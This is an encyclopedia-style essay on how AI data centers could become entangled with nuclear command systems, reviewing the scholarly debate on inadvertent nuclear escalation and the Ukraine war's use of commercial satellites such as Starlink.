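# Entanglement of AI compute with military and nuclear command systems

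## How AI data centers could become tied to nuclear command

In nuclear strategy, entanglement means that nuclear and non-nuclear missions share assets or sites, so that an attack on one harms or seems to threaten the other. The usual examples are satellites, radars and radio links that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. AI compute (the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the data centers that house them) may be becoming another example. Armed forces and intelligence agencies now buy computing from the same companies that sell it to banks and software firms, and some strategists expect states to sabotage one another's AI projects. If a data center also helped to warn of nuclear attack, a strike on it could look like the start of a nuclear war.

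### A strike on an AI campus

Suppose a company in one of two rival nuclear-armed states is several weeks into training what it expects to be the world's most capable AI model. In a separate hall on the same campus, military computers compare data from missile-warning satellites with radar tracks. The other state, which fears the model and knows little or nothing about the hall, fires conventional missiles at the campus.

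A state that attacks a rival's AI data center wants to delay the rival's progress. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that AI powers deter one another by threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance. It describes a series of escalating steps that starts with espionage and covert sabotage and can end in broader hostilities. Even a state that has gone as far as bombing a data center still hopes to avoid those hostilities. Its planners have no interest in the victim's nuclear forces and would much prefer to keep them out of the conflict.

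Besides the chips and the unfinished training run that the attacker was targeting, the victim loses one of the places where it analyzes raw sensor readings to judge whether missiles are on their way. Its satellites, radars, silos, submarines and bombers still work.

The danger is that the victim could mistake the strike for preparation for a nuclear attack. Its officers know that missiles have hit their home territory and that part of the warning system has stopped, but they do not know why the attacker chose this campus or whether more missiles will follow. The rival may have wanted to stop the model, or it may be blinding them before a nuclear strike. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, calls the second reading "misinterpreted warning". It is one way a conventional attack on shared command systems could cause inadvertent escalation, meaning that the attacker acted deliberately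 but did not expect or intend the escalation. US defense officials have stated that an attack on American nuclear command assets would be highly escalatory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

The campus is hypothetical. Neither that primer nor the longer one by Cortino and Murphy (2026), *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, lists a commercial AI campus as part of US nuclear command. How closely real sites resemble this one depends on their contracts, buildings and software, and much of that information is secret.

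### What the campus holds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier training cluster is a very large number of specialised chips, wired together closely enough to train such a model in a single calculation lasting weeks or months. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle as the biggest site as of November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing hardware alone. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

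This size makes a data center a tempting target for a strike. In *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), Brookings distinguishes these sites from the telecommunications networks that spies have targeted for decades by how much value is concentrated in one facility and how quickly its loss could become a strategic disadvantage.

Outsiders can estimate a data center's size, but the same evidence doesn't show whose work its chips are doing. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates power from satellite images, building permits, company disclosures and visible cooling equipment, and reckons that about four in five of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. As Epoch AI points out, a whole data center need not serve one training run; the operator can run many jobs at once or divide the machines among customers. An attacker with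 excellent pictures of the campus in the opening case could therefore know its power supply quite well without knowing that the warning hall exists.

AI chips do both training and inference. Training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it responds. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, such as an intelligence analyst's request to summarise intercepted messages. Training can take place almost anywhere with enough electricity, but inference works better close to users because distance adds delay.

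It is unclear whether training or inference will fill the largest sites. Brookings cites a McKinsey projection that inference will need more energy than training from 2027, but also a 2025 report from the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI that found the trend unclear. The difference matters because an attack on a campus used for inference would interrupt work that someone is relying on at that moment, while a campus used for training is mostly developing models for later use.

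The distinction also limits what the attacker can achieve. Training produces a set of weight files, which the owner can easily copy. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a rival that steals these files has the model. Vogt and Kollars of the US Naval War College note in the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* that a developer can deploy a finished model on other computing infrastructure. Destroying a training site therefore does not disable copies already deployed elsewhere. The victim in the opening case would lose its next model, or be set back by a good part of the year, but would keep its current one, including any copy its armed forces use.

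The warning hall provides a service that has to run every second, so a spare copy of its software in another city helps only if computers, data links and staff are ready there to take over.

Cloud companies plan for the loss of a data center. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, groups its data centers into regions, each with at least three physically separate availability zones. Each zone has one or more data centers with redundant power and networking, according to AWS's *Global infrastructure*. A customer who runs a service across several zones can keep it running if one building is lost. But several buildings can be damaged at once, as happened to three AWS facilities in the Middle East during Iranian drone strikes in March 2026. Using several zones also does little to protect a training cluster, whose value comes from having its chips together.

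A classified network is a government network for secret data that is kept separate from the public internet. Commercial companies run some of the computing behind such networks. AWS offers the armed forces, intelligence agencies and their contractors a Secret Cloud accredited at the Defense Department's Impact Level 6. It also has a Top Secret cloud, which it describes as having complete physical and network isolation and spanning several geographically separate regions. Network isolation stops an intruder on the commercial side from reaching secret data, but only distance protects against a missile. Two data halls on separate networks could in principle draw power from the same electrical substation.

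### From a missile warning to an order

Nuclear command and control consists of the warning sensors, communications, computers, people and procedures that leaders use to detect an attack and direct nuclear forces. Specialists usually call it NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. The American system has more than 250 components, built up piecemeal since the 1950s. The Pentagon divides its work into five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management.

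According to Cortino and Murphy, infrared satellites first detect a missile's heat within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track it.

The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system then collates the readings and assesses whether an attack is under way. It draws on two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so that a fault in one kind of sensor should not be mistaken for an attack. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe software that calculates each missile's trajectory, likely point of impact and time to target, while analytical tools check the tracks against intelligence for signs of a false alarm.

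Two Cold War accidents show how important this step is. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) recounts how a training tape in 1979 and a failed computer chip in 1980 each caused a false warning of Soviet attack that put US nuclear forces on heightened alert. Both warnings came from the computers rather than from sensors detecting a missile.

Communications systems carry the assessment to the people who must act on it, using secure telephone lines, undersea cables, aircraft and hardened satellites. Some of these communications run on commercial infrastructure. The president then decides how to respond in a series of conferences with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and US Strategic Command, which operates the nuclear forces. These conferences have to fit within the warning time, which may be as little as 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack. If the president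 orders a launch, the Pentagon's command center sends short encrypted messages to missile crews, bombers and submarines over several paths at once, a step called force direction.

An AI data center would fit most naturally into the processing step, which is already done by computers. It could sift data from a radar in Greenland, but it cannot replace the radar or the radio link to a submerged submarine.

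Tying AI data centers to nuclear command would extend a long-standing practice of sharing systems between nuclear and other missions. Saltini and colleagues note that most American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems support both nuclear and conventional missions. Some warning radars are also part of missile defense. The Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites are formally certified to carry nuclear orders, but Hays reports that they have mainly been used for conventional communications.

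### Four degrees of sharing

"Shared with the military" can mean very different things for a data center. The differences matter most when something blows up.

| What military and commercial work share | What it would look like | If a site were lost |
|---|---|---|
| The same chips | One set of processors handles a company's jobs and the military's, together or by turns | Both kinds of work stop at the same moment |
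| The same site | Separate machines stand on one campus and may rely on the same power and cooling | A strike on the commercial halls could also stop the military work, even if no missile hit the military hall |
| The same operator | One company runs commercial data centers in one place and classified ones in another | The classified work carries on, though the company may have fewer spare chips and engineers to support it |
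| Only the same model | The armed forces run their own copy on their own machines | The copy keeps working, and its successor arrives late or never |

The opening case sits in the second row. The Top Secret cloud, as AWS describes it, looks more like the third.

Real sites will not always fit into one row. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data center and Anthropic as its user, so "the operator" can be two companies with different government customers. A site can also change rows without anyone outside noticing, because satellite images don't show a workload moving from one building to another.

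Physical harm to military work decreases down the table, but alarm may not decrease at the same rate. A president who hears that missiles have hit the company that runs the classified cloud may need some time to learn that the classified cloud is undamaged.

### Military work, nuclear dependence and perceived intent

People who argue about striking AI infrastructure tend to conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether a site does military work, whether nuclear command depends on it, and whether the attacked country's leaders would think the strike was aimed at their nuclear forces.

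The military work a data center does can range from scheduling an army's truck repairs to helping choose targets. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards hit an Amazon facility in Bahrain because it supported US military and intelligence operations. Even if that claim is true, it doesn't show that the facility supported missile warning.

Nuclear command depends on a site, rather than just using it, if there is something commanders could no longer do without it. The American system has many fallbacks: two kinds of sensor, a command center in the Pentagon, hardened alternates inside mountains in Pennsylvania and Colorado, and aircraft that can take over if the ground sites fail. Losing one processing hall might make commanders slower or less confident without cutting off their warning of an attack. So in the opening case, nuclear command might not depend on the campus even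 if the campus handled warning data every day.

The line between nuclear command and other military systems seems to be blurring. The main warning and communications satellites go through a formal certification meant to show that they will perform exactly as intended in a nuclear crisis. Hays warns that newer distributed systems, which may contribute to nuclear command without certification, are arriving faster than anyone can work out how to certify them. Commanders could come to rely on such a system by habit before anyone had decided that they should. The Pentagon's certification rules are classified, so a foreign planner would struggle to find out which systems had passed.

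Leaders would judge in the minutes after a strike whether it was an attack on their nuclear forces, and their judgment might not match its effect on those forces. They might see a nuclear motive in an attack on a site that nuclear command could easily do without, or correctly attribute an attack to AI rivalry even though it had damaged their warning system. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the second possibility, arguing that nobody will misread sabotage of AI projects if every state's readiness to carry it out is common knowledge.

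That would help somewhat, because it would give the victim a less alarming explanation for the attack. But a state preparing a nuclear strike would offer the same explanation. Leaders would have to look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as whether other warning sites had gone silent, whether the attacker's missile submarines had put to sea and whether the attacks had stopped. The AI explanation is fairly easy to believe if one campus is burning and the satellites and radars still work and have detected no launch. It is much harder to believe during a war, when the attacker is already jamming satellites and the victim's generals are asking for permission to disperse their forces.

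## 1980s to 2021: the argument that conventional attacks can trigger nuclear escalation

The argument that conventional attacks can trigger nuclear escalation began with a war that NATO and the Soviet Union prepared for in the 1980s but never fought. Barry Posen, an American political scientist, expected such a war to threaten Soviet nuclear forces even if NATO used only conventional weapons. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), he warned that leaders who failed to foresee this could be driven to decisions they had never meant to make.

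That article dealt with NATO's northern flank. The Soviet navy kept many of its ballistic-missile submarines in the Arctic seas near Norway, in much the same waters as the attack submarines that threatened NATO shipping. A NATO captain hunting attack submarines might sink a missile submarine, or at least alarm the people responsible for it. Similarly, NATO aircraft on their way to bomb airfields would first have to knock out radars, which the Soviet Union also needed to detect incoming nuclear bombers. Both could happen without anyone making a mistake or disobeying an order.

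*Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen, 1992) turned this into a general theory, based on a study of NATO and Warsaw Pact forces in Europe. In the theory, one side's ordinary land, sea and air operations wear down the other's nuclear forces until the leaders under attack feel they must respond, with anything from a demonstration shot to a full attack on the enemy's nuclear weapons. This escalation is neither an accident nor a deliberate choice to fight a nuclear war. The theory applies to any two enemies that have both conventional and nuclear weapons, so it remained relevant after the Soviet Union collapsed.

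### Chinese missiles in a conventional war

China was an obvious next case because it had a fairly small nuclear arsenal and might have to fight a capable American conventional force. Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear?*, asked whether a conventional war could inadvertently push Chinese leaders to use nuclear weapons. The assets at risk included China's land-based missiles, its missile submarines and the command systems for both.

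American commanders would find it hard to leave China's nuclear forces out of a conventional war. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) reports that some Chinese missile bases run both nuclear and conventional brigades and may keep the command equipment for both in the same place. Several Chinese missiles come in nuclear and conventional versions that look alike, and the DF-26 reportedly takes either warhead. Chinese officers who detect an American underwater drone may be unable to tell whether it is following an attack submarine or one that carries nuclear missiles.

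Talmadge concluded that Chinese leaders could reasonably come to fear that the United States was trying to destroy their nuclear weapons with conventional ones, or was preparing to do so with nuclear ones. The fear would be reasonable because the damage to China's nuclear forces would be real, although wartime pessimism would make it look worse. In *Beijing’s Nuclear Option* (2018), which Majalla reprinted, Talmadge writes that Chinese leaders might then suspect that Washington wanted to disarm them as a prelude to regime change, and might choose a nuclear strike they hoped was small enough to avoid full-scale retaliation.

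Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded US forces in the Pacific, had put the odds of a US-Chinese nuclear exchange "somewhere between nil and zero". In his reply, reprinted as Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), he stands by that judgment and criticizes Talmadge for assuming an immediate, full-scale American air and missile assault and ignoring how high the nuclear threshold is. The first criticism has some force, because American forces would endanger far less of China's arsenal if they attacked only the ships and aircraft around Taiwan than if they bombed the mainland.

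### What had changed by 2018

Acton's article *Escalation Through Entanglement* shifted the argument from the battlefield to satellites and to radars, transmitters and command aircraft far from the likely fighting. Analysts had mostly overlooked these systems. Since the Cold War, they had also paid little attention to the possibility that the United States would be the one to misread an attack.

Acton (2018) noted in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review* that during the Cold War, generally only nuclear weapons could destroy an enemy's command and warning systems. By 2018, anti-satellite weapons, precise conventional missiles and cyber operations also threatened these systems.

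Until the mid-1980s, American early-warning satellites were used only to detect launches of nuclear-armed missiles. They now also help missile defenses locate conventional missiles, according to a passage from Acton's article quoted in The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*. Less is public about Russian and Chinese systems, but Russia's warning radars also track objects in space.

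The United States also had fewer backups than before. In the 1980s and 1990s it had two satellite systems for sending nuclear orders. By 2018 it was moving to a single system of four satellites, and had closed one of the two radio networks that reached its missile submarines. It planned to use six satellites to watch for missile launches. General William Shelton, then head of Air Force Space Command, acknowledged in 2014 that losing one warning satellite could leave the United States unable to monitor every potential launch continuously.

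Finally, the American, Russian and Chinese armed forces all seemed to be planning more attacks on enemy command systems in a conventional war. Acton (2018), in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities*, calls the dangerous cases "incidental attacks", in which a strike meant to weaken the enemy's conventional operations also weakens its nuclear operations because the target serves both. Acton describes three ways such attacks could lead to escalation.

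### Crisis instability

Crisis instability is pressure to use nuclear weapons early for fear of losing them or the means to command them. Acton thinks Russia and China are more likely than the United States to feel this pressure, because their leaders have long worried about an American first strike. American leaders have little reason, for now, to think either country could disarm the United States.

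Russia's nuclear warning radars also track objects in space, so they could help Russian forces shoot at American satellites during a conventional war. American commanders might destroy the radars to protect the satellites. Russian leaders would then lose part of their nuclear warning system and might conclude that attacks on their missiles were next. To protect those missiles, they could send mobile launchers out of their garrisons and put bombers on alert, or they could try to stop the attacks by threatening nuclear use. American leaders might see any of these steps as preparation to fire first.

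An attack on Russia's warning satellites could be worse. Acton and colleagues suggest that Russian leaders might respond by beginning the launch sequence for their intercontinental missiles. They could then fire the missiles at very short notice if ground radars detected an American nuclear attack or were destroyed.

### Misinterpreted warning

The campus in the opening case faces the danger of misinterpreted warning, in which the victim mistakes a non-nuclear attack for preparation for nuclear war. In Acton's example, Russia first fires conventional missiles at targets in Europe, and American defenses shoot them down. Russia then attacks the early-warning system that guides the interceptors so that its missiles can get through.

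The same warning system helps defend the American homeland against a small nuclear attack. US officials already worry that Russia might use a few nuclear weapons to force them to back down, so they could see an attack on the system as preparation for such a strike, even if they didn't fear for their own arsenal.

Attacks on communications satellites could cause the same confusion. Russian forces might jam or destroy the satellites to disrupt conventional operations, and officials in Washington might see an attempt to cut the president off from the nuclear forces. Other evidence, such as whether Russia had put its nuclear forces on alert, would help them judge its intent, although Russia might have done so anyway by that stage of a war. Acton considers the danger smaller with China, since both governments know that a Chinese first strike could not prevent massive retaliation.

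### The damage-limitation window

American leaders could also correctly decide that no nuclear attack was coming and still feel pressed to act. US nuclear strategy includes plans to limit damage to the country in a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons before launch and intercepting some of the rest. Those plans depend on surveillance satellites and aircraft to find mobile missiles, and on warning systems to guide the interceptors.

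Suppose that China starts to damage these systems in a conventional war. Even if American leaders believe that China wants only to win that war, they may worry that it could turn nuclear a week later, when the United States would be less able to find or intercept Chinese missiles. The damage-limitation window, the time in which the plans might still work, seems to be closing, and leaders may feel that they have to act before it does. Merely expecting a Chinese attack on these systems could have the same effect.

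Acton later added a preface to the article saying that damage-limitation operations would almost certainly fail against China or Russia, after some readers took the article to mean that the United States really could disarm either country. The mechanism requires only that leaders are reluctant to give up the option, perhaps because nobody has made clear to them how little it is worth. It is the hardest of the three mechanisms to judge from outside because it depends on what a president believes about secret war plans.

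Acton thinks the United States could respond by using nuclear weapons, most likely only a few, to frighten its opponent into stopping, but would more probably threaten to use them or strike anti-satellite weapons deep inside China or Russia to protect its remaining satellites. If it had avoided targets that far inland until then, such strikes would widen the war and might set off crisis instability on the other side.

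### What Russian and Chinese strategists thought

This argument depends on how governments interpret one another's actions, but until 2017 almost everyone in the debate was American. In *Entanglement* (2017), Acton, Arbatov and colleagues asked Russian and Chinese specialists how serious they thought the risk was and whether their countries' strategists agreed.

The Russian authors, Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov, believed that even a local conventional conflict could escalate quickly and unintentionally into global nuclear war. They reported that most Russian strategists disagreed. Those strategists saw the use of force as a rational political decision and thought nuclear war very unlikely because nobody would rationally start one. The three authors responded with the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which neither side wanted war and, in their view, luck prevented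 one.

Russia's leaders feared a massive disarming strike with conventional precision weapons. The authors doubted that such a strike would work, but thought the fear could still lead Moscow to use nuclear weapons early, perhaps even before the expected attack. Russia also keeps strategic submarines and bombers at the same bases as ordinary ships and aircraft, so an attack on the conventional forces could destroy some of the nuclear ones. The Soviet Union adopted this arrangement for economic and administrative convenience, not to deter attack.

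Tong Zhao and Li Bin, the Chinese authors, called the risk real and growing but somewhat less serious than many foreigners believed. They credited Chinese policy for the difference. Most Chinese experts had complete faith in their country's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, and some suspected that Americans talked about escalation to hold back China's military modernization. Chinese strategists had never given much thought to inadvertent escalation.

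A few of those experts wanted China to destroy American early-warning satellites in a conventional war, so that Chinese conventional missiles could reach their targets. Acton uses nearly the same attack as his example of misinterpreted warning. Others argued that China should be ready to attack the American missile-defense battery in South Korea. Zhao and Li expected Chinese leaders to find such a strike understandable but American leaders to find it extremely provocative.

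Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel, in *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), found that Chinese strategists were confident that a war with the United States would not go nuclear. Americans worried more that it would, but were more confident that a nuclear exchange could stay limited. If both are wrong, China may not see the first nuclear use coming and the United States may not be able to contain what follows.

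### Cyber operations against command systems

Computer intrusions are harder to interpret than the bombing of a radar, because an intruder who wants to damage a system may start the same way as one who wants to read its files. Defenders who find unfamiliar code in a warning system during a war have to guess its purpose, and may mistake a spying tool for a weapon. Acton describes two other ways a conflict could escalate. Malware could spread by accident from a conventional military system to a nuclear one, or one state in a confrontation could blame its opponent for a third party's attack.

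The American system has become more exposed as the Pentagon has replaced older equipment with digital systems. Chinese experts believed the United States was considering cyber attacks on other countries' missiles and command systems. To prepare for such attacks, American operators would have to probe Chinese networks constantly in peacetime. Chinese defenders would sometimes detect these probes and go into the next crisis already suspecting that their nuclear forces might not work.

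The Russian authors were less concerned about the command systems of strategic nuclear forces. In their chapter, which Carnegie Moscow Center (2017) published separately, they judged that these systems were isolated and protected well enough to be, in all probability, safe from cyber attack. They worried more about the radio links that control satellites, especially missile-warning satellites. An attacker could cut these links or use them to create a false warning, which was dangerous because Russia and the United States both had plans to launch on warning of an attack.

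### The case against

In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (2021), Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa reject most of this argument. They say the theory of entanglement depends on the old idea that a state will "use or lose" its nuclear weapons, which they call a false dilemma. A leader who fears a disarming attack can negotiate, surrender, retaliate with conventional weapons, send submarines to sea, disperse missiles or issue nuclear threats. They argue that launching a nuclear attack on a country that can absorb it and retaliate is the worst choice, and that it invites the attack the leader wanted to avoid.

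In their view, a limited nuclear strike would not solve the problem. Such a strike frightens an opponent because bigger ones might follow, but a state with a vulnerable arsenal would risk losing the rest of it in the retaliation. A state with a secure arsenal can make that threat, but it isn't in danger of losing its weapons in the first place.

They also examine China, whose missile units did not routinely hold nuclear warheads in 2021. Its early-warning system was weak, and the party leadership kept tight control to stop officers launching on their own authority. China would more plausibly move its missiles into tunnels than fire them. A state often wouldn't have time to fire first. If it detected a bomber 100 kilometers away, flying at 1,000 kilometers per hour, it would have about six minutes to identify the aircraft, reach its leaders, decide and launch.

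The bomber calculation is a good answer to the fear that a state will fire because it sees an aircraft that might carry nuclear weapons. It has little bearing on an attack on command systems, because a country that has lost its warning satellites may have hours or days to worry about what comes next.

Acton's view of rational choice is closer to Kroenig and Massa's than it sounds. Acton also thinks an immediate nuclear launch is less likely than threats, alerts and wider conventional strikes. Kroenig and Massa list threats and alerts as alternatives to starting a nuclear war, while Acton thinks these steps could cause one because the other side may misread them. Kroenig and Massa accept that alerts, or giving more officers authority to launch, could increase the risk of a nuclear accident, a danger that Posen had raised. They call this plausible and worth more study, but see it as marginal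 to the theory.

Their historical evidence is mostly about weapons. In the Korean War, American bombers of types that could carry nuclear bombs flew conventional raids and fought Soviet fighters. India used its nuclear-capable Mirage 2000 aircraft against Pakistani forces in 1999 and again in 2019. None of these cases led to nuclear escalation, which is good evidence that governments don't panic whenever an enemy uses nuclear-capable aircraft. But none involved destroying a nuclear power's warning or command system.

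The closest case is the 1991 Gulf War. The US-led coalition wrecked Iraq's command system in the opening phase, and Saddam Hussein, who had chemical weapons, did not use them. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and its opponents were threatening nuclear retaliation. Kroenig and Massa call the war an imperfect analogue. They also acknowledge that nuclear powers have never fought a large war against each other that could test the theory.

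History has therefore not settled the matter. Kroenig and Massa would expect no nuclear war, but Acton would expect roughly the same of decades in which nobody fought the kind of war that the article describes. Ukraine's attacks on Russian warning radars in 2024 came after this exchange.

In *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* (2021), written for a study in support of US Strategic Command, Benjamin Bahney and Anna Péczeli accept about half of the sceptical case. They argue that weapons able to carry either nuclear or conventional warheads are nothing new, and that countries have long based nuclear and conventional forces together without disaster. They think the main danger comes from threats to shared command and warning systems. Cyber and anti-satellite attacks on these systems would be especially tempting early in a crisis, because some are reversible,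 they may kill nobody, and the victim may need time to work out who was responsible. This view seems to fit the evidence better than either extreme, since the reassuring history covers shared weapons and bases but includes little about shared command systems.

### Nuclear threats to protect command systems

Kroenig and Massa also argue that entanglement can keep the peace. Shared systems give an attacker more targets to destroy, so a disarming strike is less likely to succeed. Leaders who fear escalation may also avoid attacking those systems, and governments have tried to encourage that fear.

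In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Trump administration warned that it might consider using nuclear weapons after non-nuclear attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, or on their "command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities". Acton knew of no earlier explicit American threat like this and thought it a poor one. He argued that destroying a satellite would almost certainly kill nobody, while a resulting nuclear war could kill tens or even hundreds of millions. Russian or Chinese leaders might therefore reasonably assume that the president was bluffing and attack anyway, leaving the president to choose between backing down and starting a nuclear war.

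The Biden administration did not repeat that explicit threat in its 2022 review. It said it would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, though it still expected them to deter a narrow range of very serious non-nuclear attacks. That range could include an attack on the warning system, though the wording doesn't mention one.

Russia's 2020 doctrine allowed for nuclear use if an enemy attack on critical government or military sites, even a non-nuclear one, prevented its nuclear forces from responding. President Putin approved a new version in November 2024 that kept this condition and loosened another, so that a conventional attack could justify nuclear use if it critically threatened Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity. China's no-first-use pledge makes no exception for attacks on its command systems, although foreign officials doubt that China would keep the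 pledge if its nuclear forces were attacked.

An attacker can learn from these policies that some targets are dangerous to strike, but not which ones. The attacker can look up the location of a large warning radar, but only the defender knows whether an ordinary-looking communications site would count as critical to nuclear retaliation.

### What could make the danger better or worse

Separating nuclear command from all other systems to reduce the risk of escalation would be expensive, and Bahney and Péczeli point out that it could backfire. An adversary that didn't believe in the separation might attack a purely nuclear system, thinking this would also damage conventional operations. The victim would then have even more reason to expect a nuclear attack than if the system had been shared.

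Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, expects new weapons to increase the danger on balance. Russia's warning satellites, for example, may have had no role in conventional war, but they would probably be the best way to detect the launch of long-range hypersonic gliders, which fly too low for warning radars to detect well. If the United States deployed such gliders with conventional warheads, it would have a reason to attack the satellites.

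A country that plans to launch its missiles while an attack is on its way, instead of retaliating afterwards, has more to lose when its warning system fails. In 2019 China appeared to be considering such a policy, and by 2021 Bahney and Péczeli described the shift as under way. American strikes on China's warning system would therefore frighten Chinese leaders more than before. Acton thinks the danger would fall if the United States and Russia relied less on such plans themselves.

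Governments could also reduce the need for some attacks on command systems. NATO has few troops in the Baltic states and would have to bring in reinforcements after a Russian invasion. To gain time, the United States would probably strike deep inside Russia, including at command systems. A larger permanent force there would make those strikes less necessary, but Acton concedes that Russian leaders would see it as a provocation.

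## 2022 to 2025: commercial satellites and warning radars in the Ukraine war

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led to events that had been only hypothetical in the debate over entanglement. Ukraine's army came to rely on satellites owned by American companies, so Russia had to decide whether to treat a private network as a military target. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, also attacked missile-warning radars and bombers belonging to Russia's nuclear forces.

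### How Ukraine came to depend on commercial satellites

Starlink is a broadband service that Elon Musk's company SpaceX provides through thousands of satellites in low orbit. The first terminals reached Ukraine on February 28, 2022, four days after the invasion began. By December 2023 about 47,000 were working there, and by autumn 2025 Ukraine had around 200,000, according to *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina 2026). Only half of those had come through official channels. The armed forces may have been using as many as 100,000 terminals by early 2025.

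Ukrainian units use Starlink to pass on intelligence, watch live video from drones, direct artillery and connect command posts. One artillery soldier said a live drone feed let the unit begin observing a target and open fire within three to five minutes. Without it, the crew would have to wait for coordinates and would shoot less accurately. According to *Russia Threatens to Target Commercial Satellites*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, commercial satellites also helped to track Russian troops, find humanitarian corridors and collect evidence of war crimes.

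An ordinary Starlink satellite can carry both a drone's video and a family's phone call, much as military and commercial customers can share the same chips in a data center. In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company was restricting the use of its commercial service for steering attack drones. SpaceX also sells Starshield, a military service that uses Starlink technology under government contracts, mostly with the Pentagon. In December 2024, news emerged of a Pentagon contract to move 2,500 terminals already in Ukraine to Starshield, in addition to 500 under an earlier agreement.

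### Russia's warning at the United Nations

Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official responsible for arms control, warned the West about these satellites at a UN meeting on September 12, 2022, as Space.com reported in *Russia says private satellites could become 'legitimate target' during wartime*. He repeated the warning to the General Assembly's disarmament committee on October 26. EarthSky's *Russia threatens attacks on civilian satellites* (2022) quotes the Russian mission's English text: "Quasi-civilian infrastructure may become a legitimate target for retaliation." In *US satellites may be legitimate targets if used in conflict in Ukraine*, the Russian state news agency TASS ends the sentence with "a retaliation strike", which sounds more like a physical attack.

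Vorontsov said the United States and its allies were indirectly taking part in the war by using civilian satellites for military purposes. The speech did not name SpaceX or explain how much military use would make a satellite "quasi-civilian". The law of armed conflict has its own test for objects with both civilian and military uses, but CSIS notes that the test sets no clear threshold for commercial satellites.

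The White House replied the next day. John Kirby, a spokesman for the National Security Council, said the United States would respond to any attack in a way "appropriate to the threat that's posed to our infrastructure", DW reported. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, said the response would come "in a time and manner of our choosing". Neither official said what the response would be, but both called the privately owned satellites American infrastructure. An attack on SpaceX would therefore be a matter between two nuclear powers, even if Russia had intended only to stop a Ukrainian drone.

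Vladimir Yermakov, who headed the Russian foreign ministry's arms control department, later repeated the threat at the UN, TASS reported in *Quasi-civilian space facilities likely targets for retaliatory strike*.

### Hacking and jamming, but no missiles

Russia had already attacked a commercial satellite network eight months before the October speech. On February 24, 2022, about an hour before the invasion, Russian hackers cut off users of a network belonging to Viasat, an American company that supplied secure communications to Ukraine's armed forces. They disabled customers' modems on the ground and did not attack the satellite. Viasat said the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines, which kept generating electricity.

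The United States, Britain and the European Union publicly blamed Russia that May. They did not respond with force, even though the attack had hit an American company and spread into NATO countries. Russia also jammed Starlink terminals in Ukraine, but SpaceX soon overcame the jamming with software updates, according to CSIS.

Russia had shown before the war that it could destroy a satellite. In November 2021 it fired a missile at one of its own dead satellites, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. Fortune (2024) reported that the White House said in February 2024 that Russia was pursuing a new anti-satellite weapon but had not deployed it. A few months later John Plumb, then the Pentagon's top official for space policy, told Congress that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to put in space. *Leaked Slides Show China, Russia’s Plan to Destroy Starlink* (Chiu,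 July 2026) described proposals from a secret military forum that ranged from diplomatic pressure to physically disabling Starlink satellites.

As of late 2026, however, there was no public evidence that Russia had physically attacked a commercial satellite. Fear of American retaliation may be one reason. But Starlink is a poor target for missiles, since SpaceX has thousands of satellites and can launch more, and the debris would endanger Russia's own satellites. Jamming is cheaper, and Russia can stop it more easily. It is hard to tell how much of Russia's restraint came from the American warning.

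Most of these practical obstacles would not protect a frontier training cluster, because it stays in one place and destroying it would leave no debris in orbit. Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centers in the autumn of 2026.

### The Starshield restrictions of 2026

Russia's threat may have limited Ukraine's use of the satellites anyway. On October 14, 2026, Ukrainian drones began losing their Starshield connections when they flew faster than about 160 kilometers per hour. Recorded hits on Russian equipment that day were 71% below the previous month's average, according to an open-source intelligence project that Kuragina cites.

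Musk later wrote in a post that Starlink could serve military infrastructure but not "unequivocally offensive strikes that make it fair game to be struck back", and warned that destroying the satellites could fill space with debris (Meduza, 2026). Ukraine's armed forces had already rejected Musk's accusation that they were using Starlink for offensive drone strikes, saying that the service did not work over Russian territory.

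Musk's explanation may be incomplete. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, Reuters, 2026) traced the order to the Trump administration, while sources in CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* said the decision was Musk's. The restrictions ended on October 24. On November 12, President Volodymyr Zelensky said they were back. *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again* (Ravid, 2026) noted that the slowdown came while two American envoys were meeting Vladimir Putin. The purpose might have been to help those talks rather than to protect satellites.

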